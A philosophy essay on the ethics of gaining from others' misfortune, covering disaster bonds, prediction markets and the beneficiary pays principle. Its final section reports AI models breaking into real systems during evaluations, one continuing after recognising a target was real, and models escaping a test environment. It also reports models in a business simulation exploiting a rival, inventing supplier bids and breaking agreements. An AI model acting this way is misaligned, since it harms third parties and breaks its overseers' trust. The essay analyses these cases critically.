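The second step has respectable support. Thomas Hurka argued in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) that loving what is evil is bad in itself. In "Involuntary Sins" (1985), Robert Adams argued that people can be to blame for states of mind they didn't choose, such as unjustified anger or contempt. On a quality-of-will view, a wish can also count against someone even if it changes nothing. It would be odd to say that spending every evening hoping strangers will die under rubble doesn't reflect badly on a man.

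But that man wants the deaths for their own sake, or at least doesn't mind them. Mr Green may want only the money, and it isn't clear that he wants the earthquake even as a means of getting it. Suppose he had a button that would prevent the earthquake and make his bonds worthless. A decent investor would press it immediately. The aunt who let a child drown for an inheritance faced roughly that choice and didn't prevent the death. If Mr Green would press the button, he wants only to own the bonds if the earthquake is going to happen anyway, which is much more innocent than wanting the earthquake.

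Participants in the third experiment rated Mr Green's desire for a hurricane at more than 7 out of 9, although the story contained nothing about his feelings. They inferred the desire from the bet. That inference may be wrong about many investors, but it is reasonable, because people with money on a result do come to hope for it. Mr Green could have predicted this when he bought the bonds. Unlike an heir, who doesn't choose to be in somebody's will, he chose to pay for his interest in the earthquake. If he now watches the news from the region hoping for a disaster, others can reasonably criticise him for having put himself in that position. This is a fairly small fault, and a score just below the middle of the scale seems about right.

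Mr Green's bet can harm victims of the earthquake, though his defenders say it harms nobody. The effect depends on who issued his bonds, because the issuer has to pay him after the earthquake. If the issuer is a rich investment fund on another continent, no victim is worse off, but a local insurer would owe him money just when its customers' houses have fallen down. His bet would then make the disaster worse for some victims, and their complaint against it would not depend on his desires.

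Defenders also say that such investments spread risk. Real catastrophe bonds do, because they divide an insurer's losses among many investors who can bear them. The hedged Mr Green reduces his firm's risk too. But the unhedged Mr Green had no risk to offset, and his bet creates risk for both him and the issuer.

A bet can also reveal useful information, depending on its subject. Nobody can predict earthquakes well, so the country's government would learn little from a rise in the price of Mr Green's bonds. Short sellers can reveal more. The investor Jim Chanos bet against the energy company Enron before its fraud became public, and his doubts helped to get journalists interested. If Widgetron's shares are overpriced, Mr Brown's short sale may protect people who would otherwise have bought them at $15.

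A company that sells annuities is a closer comparison to the investor than a doctor or an insurer is. A doctor earns money from illness, but by treating it. An insurer would have no customers if nothing ever went wrong, but it loses money each time a customer's house burns down. An annuity company pays its customers a yearly income until they die, so it makes more money when they die young. If a financial interest in other people's deaths were enough to make someone blameworthy, we would have to blame annuity companies. We don't, presumably because their customers want a secure income and the companies' interest in their deaths is a by-product of providing it.

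The hedging result poses a problem for both sides. Someone who thinks only the effects of a bet matter has to explain why people judge two purchases of the same bonds so differently when neither affects the weather. He can point out that one purchase protects the firm and the other is only a gamble, but that difference explains why hedging is useful, not why speculating deserves blame.

The hedged manager poses a less obvious problem for the other side. Before he bought his bonds, his firm would have lost a great deal in a hurricane, so he had a strong reason to hope for calm weather. Now he has no financial reason to care. If it is a fault to acquire a stake that makes one want a disaster, it should be at least a slight fault to give up a stake that made one want to avoid it. Participants saw no fault at all, so they may be considering whether he had a legitimate purpose, and not only what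 he was likely to want afterwards.

The case of a manager who over-hedges would help separate these ideas. Suppose his firm would lose $10 million in a hurricane. Bonds that pay $10 million if the hurricane comes make him indifferent to whether it does, while bonds that pay $15 million leave the firm $5 million better off if it does. On the wicked-desires account, he should start to attract blame once the payment exceeds $10 million, even though most of his purchase is still protection.

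Insurance law has made a similar distinction for centuries. In Britain, the Life Assurance Act 1774 prohibited people from insuring lives in which they had no interest, after gamblers had taken out policies on strangers and public figures. A wife could insure her husband's life because she would lose by his death. Justice Holmes gave a reason for the rule in the US Supreme Court case *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), writing that a policy without such an interest creates a "sinister counter interest" in the person's death. But the court let people who had properly insured their own lives sell the policies to strangers, and investors now buy such policies in bulk. Inbar and colleagues mention "death bonds", which banks create by pooling them.

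Holmes worried about what a policyholder might do as well as what he might wish. A person with a reason to want someone dead may find a way to contribute to the death. Nobody can help cause an earthquake, so the oldest objection to betting on misfortune does not apply to Mr Green's case.

### Markets on wars, fires and deaths

That objection applies to many of the bets now sold in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, often a dollar, if an event happens. If a one-dollar contract costs 20 cents, traders collectively think the event has about a one in five chance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts trading on federally regulated US exchanges at more than $25 billion in 2025.

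Disputes about such markets predate the companies that now run them. In 2003 the Pentagon abandoned a planned market on political events in the Middle East after senators complained that it would let people bet on terrorist attacks. Lelieveld and colleagues mention websites that offered bets on how many large hurricanes would hit the United States, then withdrew the bets after a public outcry. In January 2025, while California was prosecuting people for raising rents after the Los Angeles fires, users of the prediction market Polymarket bet on how far the same fires would spread. In 2026, after criticism on social media, Polymarket removed a market on whether someone would detonate a nuclear weapon, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). A contract on the fate of Iran's supreme leader, on the rival exchange Kalshi, attracted $54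 million in trading, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*.

Supporters of these markets argue that the prices help people prepare. Someone deciding whether to leave a neighbourhood in Los Angeles might well want to know what people with money at stake expect the fire to do. This is a good argument for allowing the markets, but it doesn't show that every trader has an admirable motive, and most of them aren't trading to help with evacuations.

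Deaths are different from earthquakes because people can cause them. In the 1990s an American engineer, Jim Bell, proposed an anonymous system in which people would bet on the date of a public figure's death. The person most likely to guess right would be the killer, who could collect the money. Most bettors couldn't kill anyone themselves, but their losing bets would make up the killer's reward. So even if a bettor can't affect an event himself, his bet may still do harm if someone else in the market can.

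Wildfires are somewhere in between. Lightning starts some of them, but anyone with a box of matches can start another.

### What American regulators now allow

The main American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has had the power since 2010 to block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. How it uses this power has changed with the administration. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that in May 2025 the agency dropped an appeal in litigation over this power, and in February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal to specify which contracts it would treat as contrary to the public interest.

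The CFTC proposed a replacement in June 2026, in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It had to decide, among other things, when a contract "involves" a forbidden subject. The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets* gives one of the agency's examples, a bet on whether Islamic State would carry out an attack in Baghdad that killed more than ten civilians. The agency counted this bet as involving terrorism, but not a bet on whether officials would improve airport screening.

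The agency approved the final version on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) explains that the rule sets up a 90-day review and doesn't ban any contract automatically. If the agency issues no order by the end of the review, the exchange may keep offering the contract. But the agency expects to find that almost all contracts that pay directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

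Earthquakes and hurricanes aren't on the agency's list, so Mr Green's bet would not fall under this review. The agency will consider whether a contract is useful for hedging or for discovering prices, whether someone could manipulate the result, and whether traders might misuse confidential information. These criteria have little to do with wicked desires, and a contract that made thousands of people hope for a flood could meet all of them. That seems reasonable, since a regulator can do much more about manipulation than about what people hope for.

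Congress may go further by taking away the agency's discretion and adding individual deaths to the list. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would prohibit contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that it was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber. The House has until 3 January 2027 to pass it.

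One of its two sponsors, Adam Schiff, mentioned insider trading and national security as well as "basic morality". The other, John Curtis, argued that nobody should have a financial incentive to profit from terrorism, war or another person's death. Curtis's argument is closer to what participants in the experiments seemed to think, but taken literally it would also cover annuities and life insurance.

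### Bettors with power or secret knowledge

If a man bets that a wildfire will burn 20,000 acres and lights a second fire to make sure, he is an arsonist and is responsible for what his fire destroys, while the bet is only his motive. Less dramatic kinds of influence are more likely in practice, such as a fire chief with money on the result deciding where to send the crews, or a short seller spreading a false rumour about a company he is shorting. Each makes a choice that affects the outcome, and the bet gives him a reason to choose badly. The fire chief would be wrong to place the bet even if he then did his job perfectly, because the people who depend on him could no longer be sure why he sent the crews where he did.

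Secret knowledge raises a different problem. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged an American special forces soldier with using advance knowledge of a planned operation in Venezuela to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket. They allege that he made more than $400,000. This Week in Gambling reported that he had pleaded not guilty and that his trial was due to begin on 7 December. If the allegation is true, his culpability doesn't depend on whether he wanted anyone to come to harm, because he took money from traders who couldn't know what he knew and put the operation at risk. A large bet can move the price, which could warn the people about to be attacked, and this danger is greater in markets that are better at revealing information.

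Suppose Mr Green sends engineers to inspect the country before he buys more bonds, and they discover that hundreds of schools would collapse in even a moderate earthquake. He still can't affect the earthquake, but he may be able to reduce the number of children it kills by warning the government. If a warning would have led the government to close the schools, and he says nothing to protect his investment, he could be to blame for those deaths, like the aunt at the bath. He still wouldn't be to blame for the earthquake.

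Whether he is tempted to keep quiet depends on how the bonds pay out. If they pay according to the recorded strength of the shaking, he has no financial reason to withhold a warning. If they pay according to the number of dead, every life he saves reduces his profit. An investor who chooses the second kind of bond has done something worse than one who chooses the first, even before his engineers find anything, because he has arranged to lose money if he saves lives.

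## The islander enriched by a neighbour's loss

The investor chose to bet on a disaster, but people can also gain from someone else's loss without choosing to. Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, retells an example that the political philosopher Daniel Butt published in 2007. Four people, here called Agnes, Bruno, Cora and Dirk, each live on a quarter of an island. Only one plant grows there, and each must grow 200 kg of it a year to survive. In the first year Agnes works hard and grows 700 kg, while the others take life easy and grow 200 kg each.

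The next year, Dirk tries to save himself work by diverting water from Bruno's and Cora's land to his own. He miscalculates, and the water from his land and Cora's runs to Bruno's instead. Bruno's crop rises to 400 kg, while Cora and Dirk grow nothing. Dirk kills himself, and Cora will starve unless Agnes or Bruno feeds her.

Nobody left on the island has done anything wrong. Agnes has 500 kg to spare and Bruno has 200, so either could keep Cora alive, and presumably both should make sure she eats. It is harder to say which of them should give up the food.

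A person can have a remedial duty without being at fault, so Bruno's innocence doesn't settle whether he owes Cora help. The political theorist David Miller had argued that such a duty can arise from responsibility for the harm, ties to the victim or the capacity to help. Of these, only capacity distinguishes Agnes from Bruno, and Agnes has more, so most of the burden would fall on her. Butt thought this was the wrong answer because Bruno's surplus came directly from Cora's loss. He proposed that benefiting from an injustice can also give someone a remedial duty.

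### The beneficiary pays principle

Philosophers disagree about how strong the beneficiary pays principle is. Butt claims only that innocent beneficiaries of an injustice can sometimes owe its victims something. *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?* (Bazargan-Forward 2020) defines a stronger version, under which the beneficiary has an enforceable duty to transfer the benefit to the victim. The beneficiary has this duty because she benefited, whether or not she wanted the benefit or the wrongdoer meant her to have it.

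Bashshar Haydar supports the principle with two examples of theft, which Knight describes. In one, a thief takes a drug from a patient to save the life of someone who needs it more urgently. Haydar thinks the recipient should compensate the patient. In the other, Oliver steals Daniella's car and gives his own old car to Heloise. Haydar thinks Heloise owes Daniella compensation for at least part of her loss, although Heloise never had Daniella's car.

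Butt's *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* adds a case about a hedge. A woman hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock and leaves £1,000 in payment. Her enemy swaps the instructions, so the topiarist cuts the hedge next door instead. Its owner, who is on holiday, had meant to order the same work at the same price but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted and answers the door with an envelope of cash for the topiarist, but finds his neighbour, who explains what happened and asks for the money.

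Butt thinks it would be wrong to refuse her, although he reports that audiences are sharply divided. Part of the resistance comes from a worry that the philosopher David Hume raised when he had to pay for house repairs he hadn't ordered. If unrequested benefits created debts, tradesmen could repair houses unasked and send the owners bills. Butt agrees that the law shouldn't allow this. But such tradesmen choose to do the work, while neither Cora nor the woman with the untrimmed hedge chose to benefit anybody.

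Butt's main argument is that Bruno receives the benefit involuntarily but decides whether to keep it. Suppose a bully steals a child's ball and throws it over a fence into a garden. The garden's owner would be inconsistent if she condemned the theft, wished it had never happened and then refused to throw the ball back. Butt limits the duty to give up the benefit so that nobody ends up worse off than if the wrong had never occurred. Bruno therefore owes at most 200 kg, which is exactly what Cora needs.

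Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, apply the principle to a 50-year-old man who discovers that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. The next applicant on the waiting list became a mechanic, went in and out of jail and had an unhappy life. The graduate can't return his education, but Goodin and Barry think he should give up its cash value to compensate the applicant. If he finds only hints of a bribe and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it happened, he might give up $30,000 of a $100,000 benefit.

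They also think people should give up such gains even when the victim's loss is smaller. If ten students got in through bribes and only one applicant lost a place as a result, all ten should give up what they gained. The university could compensate the applicant and spend the rest on preventing bribery.

### When keeping the benefit sustains the harm

Some people who gain from the distant effects of a wrong seem to owe nothing for it. *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (Barry and Wiens, 2014) describes a man who escapes a terrorist's bomb by going into a café, where he meets a woman who becomes his business partner. They get rich, but it would be far-fetched to say that they owe the injured more than other rich people do. Goodin and Barry call benefits like theirs incidental, because nothing the victims lost has passed to the people who gained.

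Barry and Wiens propose a more exact test. An innocent beneficiary owes the victim something on account of the benefit if and only if receiving and keeping it sustains a wrongful harm. A beneficiary can sustain a harm by keeping an object, or an amount of value, to which the victim has an unmet claim, or by keeping a benefit that comes from an institution's violation of the victim's claims on that institution. Barry and Wiens think, for example, that men promoted at a law firm that unfairly holds women back owe those women something, even if no particular woman has a claim to a senior job.

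Their test supports Haydar's verdict on Heloise. Stealing Daniella's car made Oliver richer by its value, so Daniella has a claim to that amount from his possessions, including the old car he gave Heloise. If Oliver later compensates Daniella in full, Heloise may keep the old car. If somebody else compensates Daniella, Heloise may owe that person instead. By the same reasoning, if Agnes feeds Cora, Bruno may have to repay Agnes.

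This conflicts with the claim that all ten Harvard students should give up their gains, even though Christian Barry co-wrote both papers. The test seems better than that claim, at least for innocent people. If Dirk had survived and compensated Cora fully, it is hard to see whom Bruno would wrong by keeping his crop.

Barry and Wiens also allow for people who have built their plans around a benefit. Suppose Bruno had traded his extra crop for a boat before he learned about the ditch, and couldn't trade it back. He might then owe Cora less than 200 kg, though probably still something.

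The main difficulty with their test is that it depends heavily on what claims people have. Bruno owes Cora something if she had a claim to the water, but it isn't obvious that she did. In one of Barry and Wiens's cases, a thief steals Wanda's car, which makes her miss a job interview, and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. Wanda had no claim to the job. But they suggest she had a claim not to be obstructed in competing for it, and that Brent should therefore at least agree to new interviews. Cora could similarly claim a right to farm without obstruction. If philosophers can always find a claim that produces the verdict they expected, the test explains less than it appears to.

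### Why Bruno should pay, and why he should pay Cora

Some critics of the principle think it doesn't matter whether a gain and a loss came from the same injustice, and conclude that the principle treats people unfairly. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström 2017) lists Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen among them. If they are right, the usual arguments for the principle apply too widely. Agnes condemns what Dirk did as much as Bruno does, so condemning it should commit her to helping Cora too. And if the problem is that Bruno is profiting from an injustice, he could solve it by giving his surplus to the victim of a different one.

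Butt's limit on the duty provides a reply. If Bruno gives up 200 kg, he is no worse off than if Dirk had never dug the ditch. Agnes would be worse off if she gave up anything, because she would have had her 700 kg without the ditch. The limit also seems to favour Cora over the victim of some other theft, since Bruno would still have had 400 kg if that other theft had never happened.

But this works only if Bruno considers each wrong separately. If nobody had stolen anything, he would have had 200 kg, and he ends up with 200 kg whichever victim he feeds. Butt's reply therefore explains why Bruno should give up food before Agnes does better than it explains why he should give it to Cora.

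### The brute-luck alternative

Knight thinks the island case supports a rival view equally well. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of brute luck, which is luck that doesn't result from a risk they chose to run. Bruno's extra water and Cora's loss were both brute luck, while Agnes earned her surplus by working. A luck egalitarian can therefore agree that Bruno should feed Cora, without giving the injustice special importance. The verdict would change if Agnes owed part of her 700 kg to a natural talent for farming, since Knight counts talent as luck too.

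Knight separates the two views by adding a person he calls Bystander, who is as lucky as the beneficiary but whose luck harmed nobody. Suppose a fifth islander, Elsa, discovers a spring on her land, and her crop also rises from 200 to 400 kg. Under the beneficiary pays principle, Bruno gives up his whole gain and keeps 200 kg, while Elsa keeps 400. Knight thinks this is unfair, because neither did anything to deserve a different result. If they compensate Cora equally, each gives her 100 kg and keeps 300. Evening out their luck completely would leave all three with about 267 kg.

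Knight's other new character, Unfortunate, is as badly off as the victim, but nobody has wronged her. In his example, each would have $10,000 a year without help, and the beneficiary has $10,000 a year to give away. Under the principle, all of it goes to the victim, who then has $20,000 while Unfortunate still has $10,000. Knight would rather both had $15,000. On the island, half of Bruno's surplus wouldn't keep anyone alive, so if a sixth islander had lost his crop to blight, a luck egalitarian would presumably have Bruno toss a coin to decide whether that islander or Cora gets all of it.

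A defender of the principle could answer that Bruno is less entitled to his extra crop than Elsa is to hers. Knight considers several arguments for this and rejects them all. One is that the law makes people return money they received by mistake. Knight replies that this shows only how the law assigns property, not whether it does so justly. Another argument treats Bruno as a free-rider, someone who benefits from an action while others bear its burdens. Knight accepts that description but doesn't think it explains why Bruno owes more than Elsa.

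Barry and Wiens object that Knight can't explain why Bruno owes anything to Cora in particular. They add that Knight's view would also give the business partners from the café a duty, because their meeting was good luck too. Knight could accept both points, since he doesn't think the duty is owed to Cora in particular and sees no reason to exempt lucky people from helping unlucky ones.

Butt has a better answer, because he asks what one person should do when nobody systematically evens out luck. If the islanders shared all their good and bad fortune, Bruno would have nothing special to put right. But most societies let people bear their own losses unless there is a specific reason to shift those losses to someone else, and the wrong done to Cora could be such a reason. Knight can still object that Elsa keeps her good luck only because her society ignores most luck.

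### Does a shared source matter?

Duus-Otterström defends a more modest claim, that someone who is going to give up a tainted gain can have two extra reasons to give it to the victim of the injustice that produced it. He places both reasons in corrective justice, which is about righting wrongs rather than improving the overall distribution of goods.

One reason to give the gain to that victim is that doing so may defeat the wrongdoer's plan. Suppose Ada steals $100 from Bob, whom she dislikes, and gives it to Clare, the person Bob likes least. Meanwhile, someone else robs David of $100. If Clare gives her $100 to David, Ada has still succeeded in making Bob poorer. Clare can defeat the whole plan only by giving the money to Bob.

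The other reason is what Duus-Otterström calls weak restitution, which means giving a benefit to whoever would have had it without the injustice, even if they never owned it. In an example he takes from Haydar and Gerhard Øverland, Polly bribes a committee not to hire Adam, the best candidate. Sam, who knows nothing about the bribe, gets the job and earns more than he would have elsewhere. Adam never owned Sam's extra income, but he would have had it if Polly hadn't interfered. Duus-Otterström thinks this gives Sam a reason to pass it on to Adam that doesn't apply to Donna, whom somebody else cheated out of a similar job.

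Only weak restitution helps Cora. Dirk wanted the water for himself, and her loss was only a means of getting it, so feeding her wouldn't defeat any plan of his. But if Dirk had left the water alone, she would have grown 200 kg, and Bruno now has that much extra.

The same reasoning might apply to the landowner whose plot became more valuable after the flood. Duus-Otterström thinks an oil-producing country should give up the extra revenue it earns when an invader destroys a competitor's oil facilities. Some buyers who now want the landowner's plot would otherwise have bought houses in the lower streets, so part of her gain may be value that the flooded families lost. Haydar and Øverland disagree about the oil because they think the two countries compete only loosely, by selling in the same market. On their view, the landowner probably owes the families nothing special.

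Duus-Otterström admits that these reasons may be weak, perhaps only enough to break a tie. They would favour Cora over an equally hungry islander whose crop had died of blight, but a hungrier one might still come first. This makes his view much less vulnerable to Knight's Unfortunate example. It answers the Bystander example less well, because he is mainly concerned with who should receive the gain rather than who should pay. He does say Sam is a natural person to compensate Adam, because Sam has the income Adam would have earned. Bruno, unlike Elsa, similarly has the crop Cora would have grown, but Knight would ask why that should matter more than the luck Bruno and Elsa share.

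### If a landslide diverts the water

Suppose there is no Dirk, and a landslide sends Cora's water to Bruno's land. Their crops are the same as in the case with Dirk, but nobody has wronged Cora.

| View | Dirk diverts the water | A landslide diverts the water |
|---|---|---|
| Butt | Bruno owes Cora up to 200 kg | Bruno may still have a moral reason to give up his gain, but a weaker one |
| Goodin and Barry | Bruno should give up his gain, and it should go to Cora | Their argument from wrongdoing doesn't apply |
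| Barry and Wiens | Bruno owes Cora if he sustains the violation of a claim of hers | No duty based on the benefit, because there is no wrongful harm to sustain |
| Knight | Bruno's good luck should help to offset Cora's bad luck | The same |
| Duus-Otterström | Bruno has an extra reason to favour Cora | No extra reason from the beneficiary pays principle |

All these views are compatible with property rights and with a general duty to feed someone who is starving. Duus-Otterström says that if the wind blows Bob's $100 into Clare's hands, she should return it even though nobody stole it. So if Cora owned the water, Bruno would probably have to compensate her whether Dirk or a landslide had diverted it.

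The disagreement is clearest if nobody owned the water. Butt thinks people might have reason not to take advantage of losses that others suffer through no fault of their own, but he says this would need a different justification from the one he gives for cases of injustice. According to Knight, Haydar also thinks benefiting from someone's loss can sometimes create a duty even if nobody acted unjustly.

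Anyone who thinks the landslide changes nothing must think Bruno should pay for some reason other than injustice. Elsa's spring helps show what that reason is. If Bruno should still pay before Elsa, the reason can't be luck, because both gained 200 kg by luck. It must be that his gain is connected to Cora's loss. This is closer to Haydar's view than to Knight's. Many people would probably still ask Bruno first, but they may be thinking of the water as Cora's property.

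### If Bruno wants the water

So far Bruno has known nothing about the ditch. Suppose instead that he sees Dirk digging and realises the water will run onto his own land. He says nothing, plants extra and harvests 600 kg.

If Bruno could have saved Cora's crop by speaking to her, he is to blame for his silence, much like the passer-by who lets a boulder hit a woman because he will inherit her house. If he is also responsible for the loss of her crop, his duty to compensate her no longer depends on how much he gained. He should compensate her for her loss even if a storm later flattens his own plants.

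To see whether he does anything else wrong, suppose he can't prevent the loss. Cora is away until the harvest, and Dirk would ignore any objection. The water will reach Bruno's land whatever he does, so in one sense he can't avoid benefiting. But he can still decide whether to make use of Dirk's plan.

In *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak (2016) argue that someone in the islander's position can do wrong by intending, in certain ways, to benefit from the wrongdoing and acting on that intention. Most writers assume that such a person is innocent, having neither contributed to the wrong nor been able to avoid the benefit.

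Planting extra can't be enough to make Bruno culpable, because the water might otherwise go to waste. If he plants so that Cora will have food when she returns, he deserves praise. But if he does the same planting intending to keep the whole crop and let her go hungry, he has made Dirk's theft part of his own plan and is preparing to profit at her expense.

The legal scholar and theologian Cathleen Kaveny examined such conduct in "Appropriation of Evil" (2000). Catholic moral theology has long discussed cooperation with evil, in which a person's act contributes to somebody else's wrongdoing. Kaveny described appropriation as its mirror image, in which a person uses the results of somebody else's wrongdoing for her own purposes. A doctor who uses data from Nazi experiments appropriates the results of a crime but didn't help to commit it. Kaveny was partly concerned with how appropriation can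 affect the person's own character. Bruno, for example, might come to see Dirk's theft merely as useful irrigation.

Appropriation isn't always wrong. The doctor may be trying to save a patient, and ignoring the data wouldn't help the people who died in the experiments. Bruno has no such excuse, because the person whose loss he benefits from is alive and needs the food.

Someone who thinks, as Thomson does, that intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible could say that Bruno does nothing wrong until he refuses to feed Cora. His plan would show bad character, but planting would be as permissible for him as for the Bruno who wants to help. This seems plausible if he changes his mind and gives Cora the food when she comes home. He can still be criticized for his plan, but it would be strange to say that she had a complaint about the extra planting.

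His knowledge does affect what he can later say in his defence. An innocent Bruno who had grown 600 kg could argue that part of the increase came from his own labour, or that he had already built his plans around it. Goodin and Barry take both points seriously, because people ordinarily deserve to keep what they have contributed and giving up a benefit can be very disruptive. Barry and Wiens allow no such defence to someone who even suspected something was wrong with the benefit. Pasternak also argues that people who choose to benefit when they could have refrained owe the victims more than those who benefit unwittingly.

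Bruno can also become culpable if he starts out innocent and plans nothing. Until Cora comes home and tells him about the ditch, he has at most a duty he doesn't know about. If he then keeps everything, Butt thinks he can be blameworthy for refusing to give up the benefit, though not for what Dirk did. Butt thinks the refusal would be even worse if Dirk were a relative who had diverted the water for Bruno's sake. Barry and Wiens doubt that such an intention matters in itself. When a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles in 1993 to help Steffi Graf, they don't think Graf owed Seles more than other players who gained from Seles's absence did.

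If the water comes from a landslide, Bruno has no wrongdoer's plan to adopt. Suppose he hears the hillside cracking and sees where the water will go. If a warning could save Cora's crop, he would be just as much to blame for not giving one. But if it is too late to save the crop, planting extra seems to be ordinary good farming, and any blame would have to come from what he does with the harvest.

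## AI systems that take advantage of accidents

Bruno can plan, hope and feel guilty, so it makes sense to ask what he meant to do with Cora's water. It is less clear whether it makes sense to ask what an AI system meant to do. But some AI systems now trade, negotiate and attack computer networks for long stretches without anyone checking each step, and accidents create opportunities for them too.

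### An open connection that nobody noticed

The AI company Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers. A model typically gets a fictional scenario and has to find information hidden on another machine in a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in a few of these tests the models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

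An outside partner, Irregular, provided the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. Neither company noticed until July 2026, when Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems. Anthropic began the search after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models used a connection that people had left open by mistake.

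The Claude models did not leave the connection open, but it hurt no one until they broke in, whereas the boat dealer's customers were already flooded when he arrived. Suppose a security firm tells a trainee to burgle a house on a closed film set, and somebody has left the gate to the real street open. If the trainee breaks into a real house, someone else's mistake gave him the opportunity, but he caused the harm himself rather than merely profiting from it, though he may still have a good excuse.

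The excuse depends on what the trainee thought was happening. Anthropic describes what its three models believed partly by quoting their written reasoning, and the models differed. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but this never led it to stop, and in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 released a harmful program that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. The third, an internal research model, got into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

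Only Opus 4.7 clearly knew it was exploiting someone's weakness, like a trainee who notices the family photographs on the wall and carries on. A trainee who behaved like the research model would have a fairly good excuse. Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because its mistake allowed it to continue with the task.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims. The company is judging its own products, and when it published its account, it was still arranging for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review the records. But Anthropic also thinks it was less than ideal for Mythos 5 to go as far as it did, whatever the model believed, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

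### A competitor short of stock

The other documented case is a simulation, so no person lost anything. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Anthropic, the model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models run rival machines at the same location.

According to press accounts, Claude Opus 4.6 took advantage of a rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which went by the name Owen and had run short of stock. Claude World, a website that summarised the results, quotes Opus 4.6 as reasoning, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" and says it sold Owen goods at markups of 22 to 75 per cent. Roch Valley Radio reports that Opus 4.6 raised the price of its Kit Kats by 75 per cent.

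This resembles Dale's sale of a generator, and a defender could use the nonworseness claim, since Owen was free to refuse. But Futurism also reports that Opus 4.6 had deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. If that helped empty Owen's machine, Opus 4.6 was exploiting a shortage it had helped cause.

The simulation shows that a system with a profit target can treat another party's need as an opportunity without any specific instruction to look for one. It is weak evidence about whether the model is callous, because the model was told to do whatever it took to make money, and the researchers thought it behaved as it did partly because it knew it was in a game.

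Later models have varied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) finds that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model a step back and suggests that models find ways to rationalise bad behaviour that their training rewards. This fits what Mythos 5 did when it talked itself out of its correct suspicion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rivals, but cautions that this doesn't prove the model would do the same in a real business.

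### The fund and the outbreak

Neither documented case involves a natural disaster with real victims, so an invented one is more useful here. An investment fund lets an AI system choose its trades. A respiratory virus of natural origin is spreading in a port city, and health officials won't announce it for another ten days. Consider four versions:

- **Public-data trade.** The system infers the outbreak from public figures on pharmacy sales and school absences. It buys shares in a company that makes test kits.
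- **Withheld warning.** The fund has promised the city's health department that the system will send an alert if it detects an outbreak. The system delays the alert for six days while it buys shares, because the news would raise their price. Ines, a nurse, catches the virus on a ward that would have taken precautions.
- **Bad advice.** A client asks whether to close his fish-packing plant. The system tells him to stay open, because the shares will rise further if the outbreak lasts longer. Tomas, who works there, is infected.
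- **Lucky shares.** The system has noticed nothing. It bought the shares in the spring because of a tax change, and now they double.

The public-data trade infects nobody, and anyone else could have studied the same figures. In the withheld-warning case, the fund has promised to raise the alarm, as a paid flood warden does, and breaks that promise by staying silent. In the bad-advice case, the advice adds to the danger. The client makes the final decision, but he doesn't know about the outbreak, and under the principle in *R v Latif* only an informed choice would shift responsibility to him. The lucky shares are like the landowner's plot on high ground.

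In all four versions the fund's investors get the money, because the system owns nothing. So if gaining from someone's misfortune creates a duty to help, the investors have that duty. Here the system acts and the investors profit, whereas a human who exploits a disaster usually does both, like the dealer who set the price of the boats and kept the profit.

If Priya, a human trader, did exactly the same things as the system to earn a bonus, Ines and Tomas would be just as ill, from the same causes. But nobody would doubt that Priya understood what illness means to a nurse and chose her bonus anyway. Ines could resent her, and Priya could apologise, repay the bonus or go to prison. Even in the public-data trade, some people would hold it against Priya if she hoped for a long outbreak, as they did with the investor's "wicked desire" for an earthquake.

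Her manager can reasonably expect an adult to know that she mustn't withhold a health warning to get a better price. Someone who puts an AI system in charge can't assume the same of the system, at least not without testing it, and so may bear more of the blame than the manager would for a withheld warning.

Suppose, in a similar case, a criminal releases a computer virus that shuts down a firm storing medical records, and an AI system runs sales for the firm's main rival. The system does nothing wrong by offering stranded clinics storage at the usual price, and it gains by luck if they switch before it notices the attack. But it adds to the harm if it advises clinics to leave infected machines running, or if the rival has agreed to share any repair it finds and the system delays one to win customers. The criminal remains to blame for the attack, but that doesn't excuse the system for the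 extra days of disruption it causes.

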